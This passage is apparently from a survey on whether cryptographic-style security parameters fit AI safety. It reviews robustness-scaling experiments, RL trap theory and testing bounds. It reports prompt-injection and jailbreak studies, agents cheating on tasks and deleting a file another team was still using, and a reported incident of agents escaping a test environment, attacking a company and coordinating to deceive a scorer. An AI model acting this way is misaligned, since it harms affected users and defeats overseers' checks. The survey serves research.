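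*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines such a game for language models and the agents built on them. The game collects data and trains a model. An attacker then chooses a prompt and, depending on the version, may also inspect the model, tamper with its training data or add text to its context. The attacker wins if the answer violates a predicate φ, which specifies the acceptable answers for each prompt and context. A system is p-complete if it answers acceptably with probability at least p when nobody interferes. The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus 1 - p, and the system is secure if no polynomial-time attacker has an advantage greater than ε.

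This definition contains no λ. Villa and colleagues describe cryptographic security in terms of negligible advantage, but in their own definition p and ε are fixed numbers. Fixed numbers are sensible for a single system, but the definition then doesn't specify what quantity "polynomial-time" is polynomial in. A model that accepts prompts up to a fixed length has finitely many possible prompts. Trying them all could take longer than the age of the universe, but it is a constant amount of work, so it formally counts as efficient.

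The predicate φ is also hard to define. Villa and colleagues accept that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that judgments of unsafe output are subjective, which prevents a deterministic cryptographic definition. That paper uses λ for a setting of its sampling method. This λ is not a security parameter either, since in one experiment safety was highest at λ = 8 and lower at very small and very large values.

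*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to verify how a developer trained a model, and uses a genuine security parameter λ. This λ governs the hash functions and digital signatures that protect the training record, and an attacker can forge them with only negligible probability. A larger λ makes the record harder to falsify but has no bearing on whether the training produced a safe model. None of these three proposals ties λ to a measurable property on which a model's safety would depend, such as its number of parameters.

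### One model or a family of models

An obvious objection to any asymptotic definition of this kind is that a trained model, like the DES cipher, has only one size. Christiano and colleagues' theorem is not useful for a single function either, because a class with one member has VC dimension 0 and the attacker has no other function to choose.

The natural reply is that the training recipe defines a family of models. Given a number of parameters and an amount of data, it produces a model of that size, much as a key-generation algorithm produces a key of length λ. The definitions of Villa and colleagues fit this reading, since they apply to the algorithms for training and answering, and each run of their game trains a new model.

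Defining security over a recipe rather than a fixed model also avoids a technical problem. If a fixed model fails on at least one prompt, a program that prints that prompt defeats it immediately, even if nobody knows which program it is. A definition that covers all efficient attackers on a fixed model can therefore be met only if no failing prompt exists. Cryptographers have the same problem with a fixed hash function, for which colliding inputs must exist. If a new model is trained each time the game is played, a memorized prompt wins only if it works on most models the recipe produces.

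But the probability then ranges over training runs as well as answers, and a developer usually deploys the result of one run. An average failure probability of 1 percent could mean that every run produces a model that fails on 1 percent of attacks, or that one run in a hundred produces a model that always fails. To ensure that at most 1 percent of runs produce a model that fails more than 1 percent of the time, the average would have to be at most 10^-4, by Markov's inequality. Someone who distrusts an encryption key can easily generate another, but a large training run is very expensive to repeat.

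The recipe would also have to stay the same as the size changes. Developers tend to change the data, the architecture and the later stages of training between generations, so consecutive models may not belong to one family. Even with a fixed recipe, someone would have to show that failures become rarer with size, which is at present an experimental question. If the attacker is the model itself, a larger size strengthens the attacker, whereas a larger λ strengthens only the defense.

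The definition of Villa and colleagues could instead take the concrete form that Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway used for DES. It would replace "polynomial-time" with explicit limits, such as a million queries and a stated amount of computation, and keep the fixed ε. The definition would then not need a family indexed by size, though the bound would still be an average over training runs. Proving such a bound for a real model would also require φ to be precise enough to determine who won the game.

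## Model scale and thinking time in experiments

No theorem shows that a training recipe produces safer models as they get larger, but researchers can measure how often models of different sizes fail. They can also vary thinking time, or inference-time compute, which is the amount of computation a model uses to reason before it answers. A developer can increase it without training a new model. Most of these experiments count successful attacks, in which a user or a third party gets the model to break its rules.

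### More time to think

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They separately varied the amount of reasoning they requested and the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts. For each combination, they measured the share of answers in which the attacker succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks.

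Several tasks had a clear test of success. In the arithmetic tasks, the model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a specified wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one. With the attacker's resources fixed at any level, its success rate tended to zero as thinking time grew. In a browsing task, where the attacker controlled part of a web page, the success rate fell to zero in most settings. In some cases it rose before it fell. This happened when the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, probably because a model with very little thinking time could not compute it.

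Extra thinking helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. In one test, an automated attacker sought information related to harmful requests and succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking time. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the model's policies, since much of the information had legitimate uses and giving it may not have broken any rule. More thinking time can help a model apply a rule, but it does not settle what a vague rule forbids. If the rules are unclear for some share of requests, the measured failure rate may level off near that share.

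Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of thinking time | Share of attempts that succeeded | Prompts from other levels that also worked here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 9.1% | 29 of 80 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 24 of 80 |
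| 3 | 6.4% | 17 of 80 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 16 of 80 |
| 5 (most) | 4.4% | 15 of 80 |

The testers needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and about 23 at the highest. That is a real improvement, but these five points show no sign that the success rate is approaching zero. In the last column, the top three levels differ by only two prompts out of 80.

Even in the arithmetic tasks, the attacker's success rate tended to zero only while the attacker's resources stayed fixed. The cryptographic definition is stricter because it lets those resources grow as any polynomial in λ. Suppose an attacker with resources a succeeds with probability a/t against a model with thinking time t. This probability tends to zero for every fixed a, but it stays the same if the attacker doubles a whenever the defender doubles t. Zaremba and colleagues found that more resources generally helped the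 attacker, and they caution that they explored only a limited range of computation.

Developers also have less control over thinking time than over the length of a key. They request a level of effort, but the amount of reasoning the model does varies with the prompt. One attack made o1-mini more vulnerable by making it reason less, although a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often on average in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount, at every requested level except the lowest.

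In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust with more thinking time, but the effect reversed when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning. This can happen because longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. For example, if each 1,000 tokens of reasoning had an independent 1 percent chance of containing something harmful, 50,000 tokens would have about a 40 percent chance.

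*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that thinking time adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size do not explain this. Thinking time therefore seems to amplify the robustness models gain from training more than it substitutes for that robustness.

### Larger models against stronger attackers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied model size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. One of their two model families, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, with the same training data and a consistent architecture. In most tasks, the model made a simple classification, such as whether an email was spam, and an attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

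For models not trained against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. For movie reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100 percent against the smallest model to below 20 percent against the largest. For spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference.

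Howe and colleagues then trained the models on attacked examples, a method called adversarial training. This brought the attack success rate below 5 percent at every model size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

The researchers calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2 percent success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. On the spam task, the slope of this relationship on logarithmic axes was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender who uses 100 times as much computation forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. In Katz and Lindell's invented encryption scheme, the honest parties' work grows like λ^2 and the attacker's like λ^4, so the slope is 2 and a hundredfold increase in the honest parties' work multiplies the attacker's by 10,000.

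The slope compares growth rates, not total compute, since the defender trains the model once and the attacker spends compute on each input. The curves also shifted in the defender's favor as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. But no model, regardless of size, gained reliable protection against attacks sufficiently unlike those in training.

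*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it took to attack Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computation to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase to the same degree, and the benefit varied with the type of attack. Part of the extra computation is needed because each query to a larger model takes more. The defender also needs this extra computation for every legitimate query, so this part does not improve the defender's position relative to the attacker's.

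Attackers can use larger models too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs in which one language model attacked another. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The capability gap between attacker and target therefore predicts success. A developer who releases a stronger model widens this gap only until attackers have a model of similar strength.

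### The spread between current models

Failure rates differ greatly between the models now in use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched online in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models, working as agents, cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

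*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent, almost 80 times the lowest.

The models in this comparison differ in developer, training data, training methods and generation as well as size, so it does not isolate the effect of scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. The newer model could be larger, better trained not to cheat, or both. The estimates are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5.

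Other evidence points to training and instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each of several models 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so there is no clear trend across the three generations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and not on raw capability alone.

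Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, changed only the instructions. The strictest version reduced the cheating rate across 22 models from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. A study of scale has to hold factors like the instructions fixed, as Howe and colleagues largely could with the Pythia models.

A low average may also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheats in 20 percent of runs in one of 25 scenarios, and never in the others, has an average cheating rate of 0.8 percent. A user whose work resembles that one scenario still faces a rate of 20 percent.

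### What a fitted curve can establish

Even a well-controlled experiment measures the failure rate at only a few values of model scale or thinking time, but using either as a security parameter requires knowing how the failure rate changes as that parameter grows. If the failure rate follows a power law in thinking time t, such as 0.2/t, the error is inverse-polynomial, which is not negligible. If the rate falls exponentially, the error could be negligible, but the rate could also level off above zero.

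The table compares three invented curves for a model measured only at thinking times 1 to 4. The exponential curve is 0.282 · e^(-0.462t), and the third curve is 0.04 + 0.155 · 0.42^(t-1).

| Thinking time t | Power law | Exponential | Floor at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.28% | 4.0% |
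| 40 | 0.5% | 2.7 × 10^-9 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2.4 × 10^-21 | 4.0% |

With 500 trials at each of the first four settings, the sampling error is between 1 and 2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the three curves. At t = 40, the first two curves differ by a factor of almost two million. Measuring at t = 10 as well would distinguish all three, but other curves would fit all five points and diverge later.

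Zaremba and colleagues plot thinking time on a logarithmic scale, which can make a power law look like exponential decay. If each equal step along the axis doubles the computation t and halves the failure rate, then the failure rate is proportional to 1/t, which is a power law.

On the attacker's side, Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship

ρ/(1 - ρ) = c · κ^a,

where ρ is the probability that the attack succeeds, κ is the attacker's computation, and c and a are constants for a given model. When ρ is small, it is approximately c · κ^a, so ten times the computation multiplies the attacker's chance by 10^a. If this relationship held at every scale with a fixed exponent a, a security parameter would have to make c negligible. Otherwise some attacker with a polynomial budget could make up for the fall in c.

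Averaging over prompts can also change the shape of a curve. Suppose that on each prompt the failure probability falls like e^(-rt), where r varies between prompts and is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The average failure probability is then 1/(1 + t), a power law for large t, even though the probability falls exponentially on every prompt. In a test set of 400 prompts, the smallest r is typically around 1/400. Once t is well above 400, the prompt with the smallest r dominates the average, and the measured failure rate falls exponentially, even though the average over all the prompts users might send still falls like 1/t.

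Real data show a similar pattern. Earlier work had used a fixed power law to describe how the success of repeated attacks changes with the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examined this relationship over a wider range and found that the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of settling. At around 1,000 attempts the curve seemed to become exponential, but the paper attributes this to the limited number of prompts in the test set.

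Extrapolating from failure rates of a few percent to one in a billion requires an explanation of the curve's shape as well as a good fit. The overseer's spot checks have such an explanation, because each independent random check multiplies a cheater's chance of escaping detection by a known factor. The experiments on model size and thinking time don't provide a comparable one.

### Strengthening the system to be feared

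The developer sets a model's size before training and can set its thinking time for each use. Both quantities therefore do fairly well on the first of the four questions, who sets the security parameter, although some attacks change how long the model actually reasons. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a developer could limit the cost by reserving the longest thinking times for high-stakes decisions.

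The second question, how raising the security parameter changes the effort required of each side, is harder to answer favorably. The attack experiments involve an outside attacker and a model with no evident aims of its own. If the feared adversary is the model itself, more thinking time strengthens the adversary, just as a larger size does.

Faisal describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Weaker models might have had the same tendency without the skill to act on it, so a larger model could fail less often and still be more dangerous. For example, if scaling up halves the failure rate but makes each failure ten times as harmful, expected harm rises fivefold.

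It is easier to increase thinking time for only one side than to do the same with model size. A developer could let a separate monitoring model reason for longer without changing the monitored model's budget. The extra computation would then benefit the defender, provided the monitor does not cooperate with the model it checks.

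## The length of an agent's life

In reinforcement learning theory, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, "asymptotic" usually refers to the number of steps the agent has taken. An agent that keeps learning should make fewer mistakes over time, but its probability of failure may not fall to zero, because it may have to take fatal risks to learn.

### Regret and traps

Researchers measure the reward an agent loses while learning by its regret, which is the expected total reward of the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) minus the agent's expected total reward. A learning algorithm succeeds if its regret is sublinear, meaning regret divided by the number of steps tends to zero. For example, an agent that loses one unit of reward on each of its first 100 steps and nothing afterwards has an average regret of 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.0001 after a million.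 Regret suits low-stakes deployment, where only the sum of many small mistakes matters.

A single permanent mistake can cause regret that grows in proportion to the length of the agent's life. Suppose an agent must choose between a left door and a right door, which lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every day, and the other to a room that gives 0. An agent that opens the left door with probability p has an expected regret over 1,000 days of 1,000 · (1 - p) if the good room is on the left and 1,000 · p if it is on the right. At least one of these is 500 or more, and both increase in proportion to the number of days.

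*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) uses a similar example to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. A trap is a state after which the agent's regret grows at least in proportion to the length of its life. Most of the theory assumes that there are no traps, or that someone resets the environment after each attempt. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

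### Optimal in the limit, destroyed on the way

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret. A policy's value at any moment is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best value achievable from its current position and its own value tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the gap's average over time. Past mistakes don't count, because the comparison starts from the agent's current position. An agent locked in the room where the reward is 0 is already optimal, since no policy could do better there.

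Even this guarantee is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get near-maximal reward forever. It proves that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in such an environment will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation. The paper proves a slightly weaker result for weak optimality.

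A different pair of doors illustrates the argument. The agent chooses one to open each day. The left door always pays 0.6. The right door pays nothing and has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, after which every reward is 0. The best policy is never to open the right door, but the agent does not know this.

1. Suppose the agent opens the right door 49 times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that, from the 50th opening of the right door on, every reward is 1. A program can simulate this world, so the guarantee of optimality covers it.
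3. Until the 50th opening, both worlds give the agent the same experiences with the same probabilities. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both and never opens the right door a 50th time.
4. In the second world, a value of 1 is always available, but the agent gets at most 0.6. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The same argument works for any other number of openings, so the agent must keep opening the right door for as long as it can. It survives 50 openings with probability 61 percent, 500 with probability 0.7 percent, and n with probability 0.99^n, which tends to zero.

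The destroyed agent still satisfies the definition, because nothing it could do would earn more than 0. A guarantee about the limit can therefore hold even if the agent is certain to be destroyed.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens. An agent that opens the right door on day t with probability 1/t will open it infinitely often if it survives, but it has an 87 percent chance of surviving the first million days and about an even chance of surviving 10^30 days. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore more than this, because the argument also applies to sequences of actions, such as opening the right door ten times in a row.

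"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. Suppose the first opening of the right door is fatal with probability 1 percent, and each later opening is half as dangerous as the last. The total risk then stays below 2 percent, however often the agent opens the door. In the theorem's terms, destruction has become inaccessible, even though the agent has lost nothing. The theorem guarantees destruction only if the danger keeps recurring at or above some fixed level, but a danger that fades slowly enough can also make destruction certain.

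An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, if that date ever comes. An agent that maximizes expected reward tries the second action early on. If the reward is still 0 at step 100, the probability that it will ever be 1 is only 1 in 103. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again. It may miss a large reward, but this caution could save it in a world with traps.

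### An adviser who avoids the traps

An agent that must avoid traps needs a way to learn about them without falling into them. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, it learns from a human adviser. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or delegates, in which case the adviser picks the action and the agent observes the result. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the adviser behaves.

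Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that loses value in the long run, and so never enters a trap. Kosoy also assumes that in every state the adviser has a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre.

The agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. It delegates to the adviser whenever the adviser would never take the planned action under at least one hypothesis the agent still holds. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η. While the true hypothesis remains, the agent only takes actions that the adviser might take, all of which are safe by assumption. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most of order η · N.

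Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and let H = 1/(1 - γ) be the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, regret is at most

C · (N^6 · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1))^(1/4) · H^(-1/4),

where A is the number of actions, τ reflects how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows like H^(1/4), except with a probability that itself shrinks like H^(-1/4).

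In this limit, the horizon H tends to infinity. The designer sets η and the other parameters for a particular H. Each value of H therefore gives a different agent, so H resembles a security parameter more than an agent's age does. But the error is inverse-polynomial with a very low exponent, so a tenfold reduction in regret requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 9 and C = 1, the bound falls to 1 percent only at a horizon of about 5 × 10^16 steps. If a trap destroys half of all achievable value, a regret of 1 percent still allows a 2 percent chance of entering it at the start.

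The first assumption does not allow for any error by the adviser. The agent considers an action safe if the adviser takes it with any positive probability. If the adviser makes a fatal slip in some state one time in a million, the agent may take the same action whenever its current plan calls for it, so a rare human error could become a frequent one.

A variant of the theory relaxes this assumption for catastrophes that already threaten. It divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupted ones, and in dangerous states it lets the adviser's actions carry a probability r of catastrophe per step. If the best policy needs τ steps on average to reach safety, and if r is much larger than 1/H and τ much smaller than H, the agent's regret is of order

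r · τ^(1/4) · H^(3/4).

In one example, safety requires one particular plan of n yes-or-no choices. The adviser can recognize the right plan but searches at random, while the agent starts with a fixed list of candidate plans that includes the right one. With r = n^-5 and H = n^6, the best policy ends in catastrophe with probability of order n^-4. The adviser alone needs about 2^n steps and almost certainly fails. The agent's probability of catastrophe is of order n^(-1/4). For n = 100, ignoring constants, the probability of catastrophe is about one in 100 million for the best policy, nearly 100 percent for the adviser and 32 percent for the agent. The agent can do far better than its adviser, but its bound falls slowly, reaching only 10 percent at n = 10,000.

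### Bounds that hold at all times

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. They simulated it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a permanent trap. Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents and its own mentor, and deferred on about 7 percent of steps. In theory, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. But both results are asymptotic, and Mentee could still destroy itself when it acts on its own conclusions.

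Later work limits the risk over the agent's whole life, using a property of Bayesian learning. Suppose an agent gives the true model of its world a prior probability w and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 - δ, the probability it assigns to the true model never falls below δ · w, however long the agent lives. This is because the reciprocal of the assigned probability behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1/w, and a fortune that cannot become negative has probability at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. An agent that considers every model to which it assigns probability at least δ · w will therefore, with probability at least 1 - δ, never exclude the true one.

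*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this to an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent takes its most probable world-models until their total probability reaches β, then picks the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest. It defers to a mentor if that value is 0, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

Now consider an event that has never happened, such as a particular disaster. One possible world is identical to the true one until the disaster occurs, after which every reward is 0. Before the disaster, this world explains the evidence as well as the true one does. If it is among the models the agent considers, causing the disaster has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another action or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes the disaster for the first time is at most

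(1 - β) / v,

where v is the prior probability of that pessimistic world. The designers don't need to be able to describe the disaster, but the agent's set of models has to include the pessimistic world.

If v is 2^-100, a bound of one in a million requires 1 - β to be about 10^-36. The designer can lower the bound by raising β, but then the agent considers more models and may find fewer acceptable actions. Cohen and Hutter prove only that the probability of deferring tends to zero, so how much human time a given δ requires is unknown. They assume little about the mentor, whose policy only has to be among those the agent considers possible. However, the bound does not cover disasters that the mentor causes.

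Under a related rule, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor when the best value it expects falls to -1 or below. It also hands over control at random times, and the value it can lose from these random handovers is at most proportional to their probability.

### The price of a smaller δ

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. The agent keeps each model of the demonstrator whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as likely as it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to act instead.

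If the true model has prior probability w and the designer sets α = δ · w, the true model remains in the set at all times with probability at least 1 - δ. The agent then never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A mistake the demonstrator makes with probability one in a million is at least that rare in the agent's own choices, which is an advantage over Kosoy's rule. The theorem requires the agent's set of models to contain the demonstrator's exact policy, which is a strong assumption for a human demonstrator. It does not require the demonstrator to be safe.

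Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and A the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θ^3 over the agent's whole life is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / (δ · w)^3.

By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of questions in the first t steps is then at most t^(2/3) times the cube root of this expression. The cube root is proportional to 1/δ, so reducing δ by a factor of a thousand raises the bound by the same factor. In the overseer's spot checks, a similar reduction only required adding 10 to σ. If δ were negligible in some parameter λ, the bound would exceed every polynomial in λ.

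The bound may be far too pessimistic. In a toy example, the agent recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The agent had about half a million models of the demonstrator and used α = 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no client quit. The theorem's limit on the sum of θ^3 is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum can't exceed the expected number of questions. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible. They also have no general method for estimating w, which the designer must know to set α.

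A common way to restrain a reinforcement learner is to penalize it for departing from a trusted policy, but in practice the designer has only an imitation of that policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends using the cautious imitator as that imitation. For small enough α, the penalty then restrains the agent at least as strongly as it would with the trusted policy itself, though the agent may continue to need human help.

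*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes a method without an adviser. Before each action, a separate system estimates the probability of harm under every theory that remains plausible, and uses the highest estimate. If the threshold for plausibility is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 - δ this estimate is never too low. With a smaller δ, more theories count as plausible, so the estimate of harm is higher and more safe actions are rejected.

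### Lower risk over a longer life

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) combines safety with a bound on the number of questions the agent asks, and allows infinitely many states. It builds on a model of learning with a mentor from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). The agent predicts what the mentor would do and acts on the prediction if the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

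One guarantee for an agent that can ask a mentor for help assumes that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Let T be the planned length of the agent's life and n the number of dimensions that describe a state. The risk of catastrophe that the agent adds to the mentor's, summed over its whole life, shrinks like T^(-1/(2n+2)), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the fraction of steps on which the agent asks also tends to zero. The mentor need not be optimal, but the guarantee limits only the added risk, not the mentor's own.

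A longer life can carry less total risk because the designer chooses T in advance, and a larger T gives an agent that has a stricter standard of similarity and asks more questions. The table shows how large T has to be for the factor T^(-1/(2n+2)) to fall to 1 percent.

| Dimensions n | Planned life T (steps) | Order of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^8 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 10^12 | 10^10 |
| 5 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
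| 10 | 10^44 | 10^42 |

If a designer plans for 10^12 steps in two dimensions to lower the risk, then retires the agent after 10^8, the bound allows 10^10 questions. That is a hundred times the number of steps the agent takes, so it might ask the mentor at every step. The mentor would then be making the decisions, and the low additional risk would mean little.

The algorithm also has to measure the similarity between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which remains an open problem. Their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking, so they suggest that initial training data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

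An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. Cautious learning achieves sublinear regret under some conditions, but sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to begin exploring.

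A map can also substitute for a mentor. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) assumes that the agent knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely those states are or what rewards they give. The agent can then identify regions that it can explore without leaving them permanently. With such a map, the agent at the two locked doors would know that it cannot come back once it goes through one, but not which room gives the reward.

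## The number of tests and the estimation of rare failures

An agent may not survive a mistake long enough to learn from it, so developers also look for dangerous failures before deployment by running the system on many test cases. The number of tests, N, is an obvious candidate for a security parameter because developers choose it, the system cannot lower it, and each extra test takes about as much work as the last. But the failure rate that testing can rule out falls only in proportion to 1/N.

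### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases and testers draw N cases independently. The system passes all of them with probability (1 - p)^N, which is about e^(-pN). At p = 3/N this is e^-3, or about 5 percent, and it is lower for any higher p. After N tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. A bound of one in a thousand requires about three thousand tests without a failure, and a bound of 10^-9 requires about three billion. If the system fails exactly one of the N tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

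To rule out failure rates above ε with confidence 1 - δ, where δ is chosen separately from ε, testers need about ln(1/δ)/ε consecutive tests without a failure.

| Error rate ε | Tests for δ = 5% | Tests for δ = 10^-6 | Tests for δ = 10^-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 13,809 | 27,618 |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 13.8 million | 27.6 million |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 13.8 billion | 27.6 billion |

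Reducing δ from 5 percent to 10^-12 takes about nine times as many tests, while reducing ε by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many. If testers set δ = 2^-λ, the number of tests grows in proportion to λ, so they can make δ negligible with a modest increase in testing. The number of tests doubles with every unit of λ if they set ε = 2^-λ.

The same asymmetry appears in PAC learning. Suppose a learner has a finite list of H candidate functions, one of them correct, and picks any function that fits all m examples. A function with an error rate above ε fits them all with probability at most e^(-εm). By the union bound, the chance that any such function survives is at most H · e^(-εm), so

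m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to keep it below δ. Again the cost is logarithmic in 1/δ and linear in 1/ε.

No analysis of the test results can remove the factor 1/ε. To distinguish a system that fails on a fraction ε of cases from one that never fails, testers have to hit a failing case, and N tests do so with probability at most N · ε. The parameter δ describes only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, which more tests can reduce.

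The term ln H also matters when a developer tests several versions of a system. If the developer runs 1,000 versions on the same cases and releases one that passes them all, the 95 percent bound rises from 3/N to about 9.9/N. If the developer instead repairs the system after each failure and reruns the old cases, the later versions depend on those cases, so passing them establishes very little and a valid bound requires fresh tests.

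Even a valid bound on the failure rate can be weak if the system is used many times. A system that passes a million tests may still have a failure rate of three in a million. At that rate, it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in its next million uses.

### The aviation target of 10^-9 per hour

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before developers of language models did. Regulators expect each type of system failure that could destroy an airliner to have an average probability of at most about 10^-9 per flight hour. The figure comes from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set the total probability of such failures at 10^-7 per hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred types of potentially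 catastrophic failure and divided the total equally among them.

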